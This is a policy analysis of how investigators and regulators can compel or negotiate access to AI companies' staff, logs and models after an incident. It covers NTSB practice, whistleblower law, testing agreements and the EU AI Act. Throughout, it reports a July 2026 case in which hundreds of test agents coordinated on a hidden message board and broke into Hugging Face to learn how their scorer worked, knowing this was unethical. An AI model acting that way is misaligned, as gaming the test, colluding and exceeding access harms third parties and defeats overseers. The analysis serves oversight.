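### What staff know that records leave out

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, argued on a conference call that cold weather could make the boosters' seals fail. Their managers overruled them, and senior NASA officials approved the launch without hearing about the objection. The commission that investigated the disaster learned about the objection largely because one of the engineers, Allan McDonald, spoke up at a closed hearing.

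AI companies can lose warnings in the same way. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the on-call staff advised that the test run did not have to stop. A record could show when they gave that advice, but an investigator would have to ask them what they thought the agents were doing and whether anyone in the room disagreed.

A decision not to test leaves even less evidence. If a team drops a test because a deadline is close or because it expects a bad result, its files may look as if nobody had thought of the test.

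Staff also know about access that no list includes, such as a password that five people share or an internet connection that someone opened for an afternoon and forgot to close. And they know how containment measures work in practice. An official might follow the written instructions and switch off a service, but the engineer who last rebuilt it knows that another machine will restart it automatically.

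Memory is unreliable, especially about times, and people may remember being more worried than they were. Investigators should check important answers against the logs.

### Interviews, sworn examinations and disclosures

In the first hours of a crisis, an official needs to interview whoever is operating the system. The interview might last ten minutes and cover whether the model is still running, who can stop it and what else would stop with it. The engineer shouldn't have to take an oath, because American law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a federal official about something important, and an oath would mainly encourage them to wait for a lawyer. The official should make it easy to answer "I don't know", because a confident guess could send responders to the wrong machine.

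A sworn examination suits the later inquiry. The witness answers under oath, usually with a lawyer present, and someone makes a transcript. The examiner needs to read the logs first, because false answers are hard to spot without them. In the OpenAI case, the examiner could ask who knew about the agents' message board in late May and why the company resumed testing on 7 July.

A whistleblower makes a protected disclosure on their own initiative, and the law forbids the employer to punish them for it. Such a disclosure can arrive before an official knows there is anything to ask about. Someone on the team that saw the message board in May could have warned the government roughly six weeks before the attack. But officials cannot schedule a disclosure, so they can only provide a safe way to make one and ensure that somebody reads it promptly.

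### How the NTSB investigates

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, is the most common model for a similar agency for AI. It establishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot fine a company or ground an aircraft. Its investigators can enter an accident site and inspect related records, equipment and facilities. The board can also subpoena witnesses and documents, take sworn testimony, and ask a court to enforce its demands.

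After an airline crash, the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union usually take part in the NTSB's investigation as "parties". They lend technical experts, who work under an NTSB investigator, but the board's own staff write the analysis. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them, or release what they learn without permission. This arrangement gives the NTSB people who understand the aircraft, and each party has a reason to correct the others.

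The NTSB's investigation of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 shows why it needs to question people. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Investigators found that the panel had been missing four bolts, and that workers at Boeing's factory had opened it for a repair the previous September. Boeing could find no record of that work, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage. Two months after the accident, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not supplied the names of the 25 people on the relevant team. Boeing supplied them after the hearing.

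The NTSB had subpoena power throughout those two months but kept asking instead of using it. An AI authority could easily do the same, since it would depend on the company's help for everything else. It should decide in advance how long it will wait before issuing a subpoena, and in an emergency that should be an hour or two. Homendy later told her staff to protect the workers' identities because she worried the attention to names would discourage them from talking.

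American law also bars anyone from using any part of a report by the NTSB's board on an accident in a lawsuit for damages arising from that accident. The board can therefore say what it thinks went wrong without deciding the lawsuit, and companies have less to fear from helping. But courts do admit the investigators' factual reports, and the NTSB usually publishes its interview transcripts, so the rule protects the board's conclusions more than the engineers it interviews.

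The NTSB gives up its lead of an investigation to the FBI if the Attorney General, in consultation with the NTSB's chair, decides that an intentional crime may have caused the accident. Many AI incidents would look like crimes at first, as did the attack that Hugging Face reported to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. An AI law would need to settle who leads in such cases, because staff may speak freely to a safety investigator but refuse to speak to the police.

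### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, under an executive order, to investigate major cyberattacks roughly as the NTSB investigates crashes. Its members came from government and industry. The board had no subpoena power, so companies could refuse to answer its questions.

The board still did useful work. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft cooperated with the board's review, which concluded in 2024 that the company could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft had said publicly that it had probably worked out how the hackers got the key, but it later admitted to the board that this was wrong. It corrected the public statement four months after that admission, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

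In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees by memo. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telecoms companies, and never finished the investigation. The NTSB, by contrast, exists by statute, so only Congress can abolish it, though a president may be able to replace its members.

### Would an AI version work?

The United States has no equivalent for AI. Volunteers and researchers have catalogued about 1,600 incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2020, but they cannot compel anyone to answer questions. A bill that Sen. Warner's office (2026) published in July would create an "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board" within 90 days of becoming law. The board would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which relies on companies' goodwill to write technical standards. It seems a poor place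 to put investigators who may have to take the same companies to court.

House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that after an AI system malfunctions, the caucus will draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes. That could help Congress react quickly. But a caucus is an informal group and, unlike a congressional committee, has no subpoena power, so a company could ignore its requests.

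One objection to copying the NTSB is that frontier developers are too few and too secretive. Only about five companies would fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Aviation investigators can see the same fault at several airlines, while an AI board might investigate one company's unreleased model and find that nobody else has anything like it. The party system would also be awkward, because the people best able to check OpenAI's account of its models probably work for its competitors, and OpenAI would have good reason to exclude them from the investigation.

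The small number of companies doesn't seem a serious problem. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and the NTSB still investigates their accidents. Before an emergency, a board that dealt with five developers could get to know each of them well. But it would struggle to publish anonymous lessons, because readers would guess which company it meant.

Secrecy is a good reason both to give the board subpoena power, since a secretive company is unlikely to volunteer what it knows, and to change the party system. The victim and the cloud provider could take part, since Hugging Face's records would have been essential in July. The board could also employ its own AI specialists instead of borrowing them from rival companies.

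Slowness is a bigger weakness. NTSB investigations usually take a year or more, and a developer may replace the model several times before one ends. An AI board would need to share urgent findings within days, and a separate official would decide whether to restrict the model. The FRONTIER Act would give that decision to the Secretary of Commerce but would not create a board to investigate.

### When a witness can refuse

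Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody has to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime. A witness can rely on this privilege in an agency's inquiry as well as in court. Companies have no such privilege, so an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over in response to a valid subpoena, even if they incriminate the employee. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court added that prosecutors can't use the fact that the employee personally handed over the records as evidence against the employee.

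The government can therefore get a developer's logs but no explanation from the engineer who understands them. Few engineers would have had much to fear from prosecutors in July, because American hacking law mainly punishes people who break in intentionally. A careful lawyer might still have advised them to say nothing until the facts were clearer.

An agency such as Homeland Security can, with the Attorney General's approval, order a witness to testify despite the privilege against self-incrimination. The witness then has use immunity, which means prosecutors can't use the testimony, or any evidence they find because of it, against that witness, except in a case about lying or disobeying the order. They can still prosecute on independent evidence, but they must prove that it is independent, which can be very hard. In 1990, an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White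 House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because his immunised testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

Getting the Attorney General's approval for each witness would take too long in an emergency. Congress could instead give automatic use immunity for answers to a list of urgent questions, such as where copies of the model are running. Australia's critical infrastructure law similarly makes answers to its information-gathering directions inadmissible in most cases. An American version would also have to exclude evidence derived from the answers, or the witness could still invoke the Fifth Amendment. Prosecutors would dislike this, with some reason, so the list should be short and the immunity should not cover lies.

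Legal privilege separately protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. Companies often have lawyers run their internal investigations, partly to gain this protection. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell the company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. An official therefore can't demand to know what an engineer told the company's lawyer, but can ask the engineer what happened. In July, the useful question would have been "What did you see on the message board?" The engineer should also know that the company's lawyer represents the company, whose interests may differ from the engineer's.

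European law gives companies slightly more protection from questions. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission could require a company to provide facts and documents but could not make it admit to breaking the law. An official could ask a company when it learned of an incident, but not whether it broke the law by failing to report it. This limit should rarely matter in an emergency, when the urgent questions are factual.

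Individuals have a broader right to silence in Europe if their answers could lead to punishment of a criminal kind, but they can't use it to justify some refusals to cooperate, such as failing to turn up to a hearing. EU competition law protects lawyers' advice less than American law does, because it does not treat communications with a company's in-house lawyers as privileged.

### Contracts and fear of dismissal

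A witness who is legally required to answer may still say as little as possible for fear of losing their job. After Allan McDonald, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, testified about the Challenger disaster, the company moved him to a lesser role and restored him only after the investigating commission and Congress protested.

AI staff may also have a lot of money at stake. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

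A confidentiality agreement generally can't excuse someone from obeying a subpoena. A subpoena can be a relief to a witness who is willing but nervous, because the witness can tell the employer that they had no choice. Lawyers sometimes call this a "friendly subpoena". It addresses the confidentiality agreement but may not stop the company from finding another reason to dismiss the witness later, so witnesses still need the protection of whistleblower law.

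| Law or proposal | Status | Who it protects | What they can safely report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force in California | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from a catastrophic risk, or breaches of the Act |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal AI law |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 text | Nobody | Nothing |
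| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Senate bill, May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and failures to deal with a serious danger |

The Great American AI Act was an earlier, much longer draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Trahan's office's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) claims that it would turn the leading state laws on retaliation into national standards. That description is generous, because according to the office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, employees who faced retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay only if they had reported a violation of federal AI law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that state laws, including California's,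 already protect such reports, and that developing a dangerous model may be legal. The draft also lacks two useful features of SB 53 that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) identifies: a duty to tell staff about their rights and an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company.

The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act took over the safety provisions without the whistleblower section. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) describes nine sections, none of which protects staff who speak up. The bill would let members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Employees could use that channel too, but they would have to look elsewhere for protection from dismissal. SB 53's protections would probably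 survive, because retaliation is not one of the subjects on which the bill overrides state law.

None of the first three would clearly have helped an OpenAI employee who wanted to report in May that test agents were reaching the internet. Under SB 53, the employee would have needed reason to fear a catastrophe, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The Great American AI Act draft would have required the employee to identify a federal AI law that OpenAI had broken.

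U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would come closer. It covers employees who report what they reasonably believe is a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It also protects people who testify in or assist related investigations, and no contract can waive its protections. But because it refers to a *failure to respond*, it might not cover someone who reports a danger on the first day, before the company has had time to deal with it, or an engineer who answers an official's urgent questions without alleging wrongdoing. Congress could fix this by protecting any truthful answer to an official responding to an AI incident.

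The bill's remedies are slow. A dismissed employee would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court only if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's main sponsor, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

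*AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from the campaign group AIWI, would extend the bill to anyone with access to a system under a written agreement, which should include outside testers such as METR's researchers. It would also protect people who refuse an order that they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state AI law, such as a manager's instruction to wipe a server after the government has ordered the company to preserve it.

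## Access for safety institutes and auditors before and during a crisis

Officials would lose less time in a crisis if someone outside the company already knew its models and staff. Government safety institutes and independent researchers sometimes do, because a developer has agreed to let them in. The FRONTIER Act would give some private auditors a legal right to enter.

### Testing agreements with CAISI and AISI

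In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced models for the government. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

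Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

NIST's announcement does not specify a minimum testing period before a release, the confidentiality terms, or who decides whether to publish the results. The two sides may prefer to settle these points case by case, but in an emergency somebody would have to check whether CAISI's staff were allowed to tell other officials what they knew.

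The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on developers' consent. It tested Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had decided not to release to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours, according to *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026). Voluntary access can therefore include a dangerous model that its developer is not releasing to the public.

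The developer still chooses which models to offer for testing. OpenAI told investigators that the main model in the July attack was a research model that it did not intend for production, so no launch would have prompted a test. Even if CAISI had tested the model, it would probably have tested one agent at a time and learned little about what hundreds could do together.

In a crisis, the main benefit of these agreements would be having government staff who have already run a model, know how to set it up, and have earlier results to compare with new ones. The agreements would help much less in finding out where copies of the model are running. NIST's announcement does not mention access to logs or a role in investigating incidents.

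### The executive order of June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, allows the government up to 30 days with a model before its release. Trump had rejected an earlier draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. That draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

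The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

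Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the framework. The period depends on a planned release, so it would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. And because the threshold concerns hacking, the government might never examine a model whose main danger lies in another area, such as biology.

The order promises to protect developers' intellectual property and to restrict how the government uses and discloses what it sees. These terms make it easier for a company to agree, but depending on the wording, they could also stop a tester from warning the official who has to decide whether to restrict the model.

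Only a small circle of people can read the framework, so small developers can hardly follow its rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies finished it by the deadline at the start of August, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. By September, a coalition from the left and right was calling for its publication. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, who release models for anyone to download.

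On 13 October, when the framework was still unpublished, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models, and British officials would know less about them at the start of a crisis than they would now.

The system may also not be entirely voluntary. The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, but Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form but backed by substantial new government machinery. A company that sells to the government may not feel free to refuse. That pressure may produce more access before a release, but it gives officials no enforceable right to access once an incident has begun.

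### Outsiders inside the company

An outside evaluator already embedded at a company could start work sooner in a crisis than one who has to negotiate access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed his company to hosting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

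An embedded evaluator would know whom to ask and what normal activity looks like, but being on site would not guarantee that they learned of a problem. An evaluator who worked only with the leaders who handled the 5 July incident would not have known about the message board that another team had already seen. To be useful in an emergency, an evaluator would need access to the security team's alerts and permission to call the government without asking the company first.

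The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September calls for each company to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire the auditors by the end of the year and aim for the first board review by 31 January 2027. They are also to announce by the end of December how they will put in place controls to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", as happened at Hugging Face.

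These deadlines are short by the standards of AI policy, but the milestones CNA lists do not include any report from the auditors to the government. An auditor who found something alarming would tell the company paying for the audit, and officials would have to rely on that company to inform them.

Government guidance published on 16 October would fill part of this gap, if companies follow it. NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. They ask companies to work with outside auditors, and to preserve a model's weights and surrounding systems as far as an investigation requires. They also ask companies to tell CAISI and the National Security Agency about "control incidents" and near misses, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. (The government now calls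 CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's rules or safeguards. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident a computer system is the target. This definition of a control incident fits the July attack better than several in the proposed laws, because it covers agents in tests and does not require anyone to be hurt. The agents' use of the message board, which an OpenAI team saw in late May, would probably have qualified, at least as a near miss, but the company would have had to recognise it as such and choose to tell the government.

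### What OpenAI let METR and Redwood see

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best available test of how far voluntary access can replace compelled access. The investigators were two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended, and published their report four weeks later. They took no payment from OpenAI beyond free use of its models.

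The agreement listed seven questions, most of them about which models took part and what the agents did, thought and hid. OpenAI added one about whether the hacking test had encouraged the bad behaviour. The team had the transcripts and could question OpenAI's staff, and nine researchers talked to them in some depth. The team could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data.

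The original plan gave the team two days on OpenAI's premises, but the company invited them back twice to address gaps in the data. The team received the transcripts containing most of the relevant activity only for the third visit. A company less willing to help, or more worried about what the team might find, could have kept to the original plan without breaking any promise.

The team's findings were valuable. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. They knew that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack accelerated soon joined in. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had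 ended, including those of all the central coordinators the team identified, though the agents had also found little that helped them.

An official could use these findings to decide what to look for next time. A subpoena alone would probably not have produced them as quickly, because the team needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the data fitted together. Access by consent worked well here for understanding how and why the attack happened.

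It worked much less well for the questions an official would ask first. The report does establish which models took part, but the agreed questions did not cover whether any version was still running or where its copies were. The extent of the break-in and OpenAI's safeguards were also outside the scope. The team did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether similar incidents had happened before.

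Some of these limits were sensible. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a narrow first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner. But METR also wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour, and it could do neither at OpenAI.

METR had to take OpenAI's word on several facts, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that OpenAI's own researchers could not use the main model either. METR saw no sign that either statement was untrue. But a company mainly risks embarrassment if it lies to METR, whereas lying to a federal official about something important is a crime.

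OpenAI could also redact anything in the published report that was not already public, and it used this right to remove some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It suggested changes to the report's emphasis and tone, and the team made some edits in response. In return, the team could describe the terms of its access and state whether the redactions hid anything important. That seems a reasonable safeguard for readers, but an official would also want the missing details.

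A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted a neutral investigator to have the kind of access that the NTSB gets after a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require this once an incident is severe enough. The criticism is a bit harsh, since OpenAI let outsiders read its agents' private reasoning within weeks of an embarrassing failure. But nothing currently obliges other companies to do the same, and the next one may not.

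### A right of access for private auditors

As introduced in the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act would give two kinds of private assessor a legal right to enter. A large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it was following its own safety framework. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The biggest developers would also need an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework itself was good enough.

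Both would be entitled to access the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. An IVO would also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally, which a test before release can easily miss. A developer that denied its IVO access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The developer could still set security conditions, such as making an annual auditor read documents on its premises and restricting copying or even note-taking. METR's team could not have worked without notes, but a ban on removing files would have mattered less because the team worked on site at OpenAI. An assessor most needs permission to run its own search tools on the company's computers, which the bill does not mention. Nobody could read a thousand long transcripts without such tools.

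An IVO would have a stronger position than an auditor. The developer's conditions on access would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report, and it could refer a violation to the Attorney General. It would also have a reason to report problems, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the developer failed to make.

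The table compares how soon each kind of outside access would inform the government.

| Route | What outsiders can examine | When the government would hear | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Models, often with reduced safeguards | During the test, because CAISI is part of the government | Yes |
| June 2026 order | Models with advanced hacking abilities | During the test | Yes |
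| White House accord | For each company and its auditor to settle | No reporting date in the December milestones | Yes, because no court can enforce it |
| METR and Redwood | Transcripts, agents' messages and staff accounts | On publication, 44 days after the attack ended | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act auditor | Records, staff and systems | Within 30 days after the company receives the yearly report | No |
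| FRONTIER Act IVO | Records, staff and systems | At least every six months, with faster reports of some dangers | No |

An IVO would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk and seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If OpenAI's IVO had reached that second conclusion on 5 July, when the company found that something had seized control of an internal service, its report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack.

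Even that assumes the IVO decides quickly, because each deadline runs from when it reaches a conclusion, and the bill does not limit how long that can take. An IVO that wanted to be sure could spend a month investigating and still report on time. Congress could require the IVO to notify Commerce of a serious unexplained event within a day and send its conclusions later.

The system would also take time to start. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing developers could then wait to hire an IVO until a year after Commerce licensed the first one with room for a client. If every step took the full time allowed, the first IVO might not start work until at least 18 months after the Act passed. Until then, officials would still depend on today's voluntary arrangements.

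### Would a power in reserve help or hurt?

Ball and Frazier make a good case for voluntary testing. They argue that the president has no clear legal authority to force companies to submit models for vetting, but that companies have reasons to agree to two or three weeks of tests anyway. No developer wants to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after skipping a government test. If CAISI found a serious danger, it could warn CISA, which could help hospitals or local governments prepare. All of this could begin before Congress acts.

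They also argue that voluntary testing is the arrangement most likely to keep mandatory testing "off the table". This suggests that the possibility of compulsion already encourages companies to cooperate. But a company that cooperates only to prevent a law has less reason to do so once the law has passed. A reserve power avoids this problem if officials can use it only when a company refuses or stalls, because the company can still avoid compulsion by cooperating.

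The main worry about a reserve power is that it would make companies more guarded. METR gave OpenAI a private report with far more of the agents' reasoning than the public version. If a government could demand that report from METR, a cautious company might refuse to allow such reports. It might also send lawyers to meetings that engineers now attend alone. Either response would hinder ordinary safety research, most of which has nothing to do with a crisis.

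There is little direct evidence on whether legal powers make AI companies cooperate. Six companies signed the White House accord about two months after members of Congress introduced two bills that would allow the government to shut down their models. The bills may have encouraged them to sign, but the attack itself and pressure from the president may have done so too. The investigations of Boeing and Microsoft are also inconclusive. Boeing was slow to help investigators who had subpoena power, while Microsoft cooperated with a board that had none. Public criticism seems to have mattered in both cases.

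Aviation offers better evidence that voluntary reporting can coexist with a powerful regulator, provided that someone else receives the reports first. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, first tried to run a reporting system itself, but pilots did not trust the agency that could punish them. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have instead sent confidential reports of their own mistakes and near misses to NASA. The FAA pays for the system but receives the reports only after NASA has removed the names. It usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

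American AI policy is heading towards the arrangement that pilots distrusted. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model. A developer that lent CAISI a model without safeguards would therefore be giving access to the department that could suspend it. Moving CAISI out of the department would be slow. A simpler fix would let officials use voluntary test results to respond to an immediate danger but not to fine the company that supplied the model.

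LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold thinks the voluntary approach has already failed. Arnold says companies' own reports have "proven insufficient" and wants mandatory incident reporting, with a power to investigate serious incidents. The July case supports this when facts are needed urgently, but it also gives good reason to keep the voluntary arrangements, since OpenAI's researchers cooperated willingly and helped produce the most detailed public account of the agents' behaviour.

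Voluntary access and legal powers could work together if the terms were settled in advance. Each CAISI agreement could name the staff who would go to the company after a serious incident and the records they would see. If the company refused, or had not let them in within a few hours, an official could demand the same access by law. Under such an agreement, CAISI's staff might have gone in by invitation on the afternoon of 21 July, when OpenAI named its models. The official would have needed the legal power only if OpenAI tried to keep them from investigating an urgent question, such as whether another copy was still running.

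## Compulsory powers already in force

Governments can already compel AI companies to hand over some of this evidence. The European Commission has powers that lawmakers wrote for AI, while American officials must rely on powers that Congress wrote for defence supplies, consumer protection or crime. Each power is meant for a particular purpose, and a company can resist a demand that falls outside it. But in the first hours of a crisis, nobody may know whether they are dealing with a crime, a faulty product or a threat to national security.

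### Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the Commission three powers over providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, just under three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Before then, the Commission's AI Office could only talk to providers informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out.

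*Article 91* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any further information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It does not have to show that an incident has happened or that a model is dangerous. Logs, or a list of every saved version of a model, should count as further information if the Commission can connect them with one of the provider's duties. That should usually be easy, because providers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

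The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. It can do so if the information it got under Article 91 was not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a "systemic risk" at EU level, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. An investigation of systemic risk does not require an earlier request for information, although Lawfare presents the three powers as a sequence. In an emergency, the office could therefore start by evaluating the model.

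It would first have to consult the AI Board, which represents the EU's member countries. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March. Article 92 does not require a meeting, so officials could presumably consult the Board by email, but they should agree on this in advance.

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means", which leaves it unclear whether evaluators can see a model's weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), published on the day OpenAI named its models, makes clear that the Commission can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Evaluators can inspect and change the system's state while they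 use it. The provider must not restrict them technically, and the Commission can make the provider switch off any logging of their activity. On paper, this is far more access than METR's researchers had at OpenAI.

The main gap is staff testimony. None of the three articles expressly lets officials question an engineer or search an office. Under Article 91, the company's authorised representatives or lawyers supply the answers, and they may not know what individual teams have seen. Evaluators with an employee's level of access might, if they knew to look for it, find something like the agents' message board without staff testimony.

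Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request steps to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, a recall doesn't require such a finding, although it is a harsher step. It only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect the Commission to have good evidence.

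Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability on the market. The model that ran most of the agents in July was never on the market, so the Commission probably could not have recalled it.

None of the three articles has an emergency timetable. The Commission sets deadlines case by case, and a provider can ask for more time. Deadlines start to run on the next working day. The July attack began on a Saturday, so the deadline for a request sent that day would have started to run on Monday, when the attack was ending.

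The one urgent power in the procedural rules lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. The wording might cover an order to preserve logs. But a model can be dangerous even if its provider has broken no rule, and the Commission may need the logs to find out whether the provider has broken one.

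### What the Commission has asked so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead providers into thinking that a reply was optional. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company need not answer a simple request about an AI *system*, although a false answer can bring a fine. But under Article 91, the provider of a general-purpose *model* "shall supply" what the Commission asks for.

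Even so, a company can probably stall for a while. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. This delay is tolerable in routine supervision, but two rounds of requests could easily take longer than an emergency lasts.

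The Commission sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers. That figure comes from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as quoted in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after its release. These questions were sensible but general, and the Commission would not have learned from the answers what OpenAI's agents had done in July.

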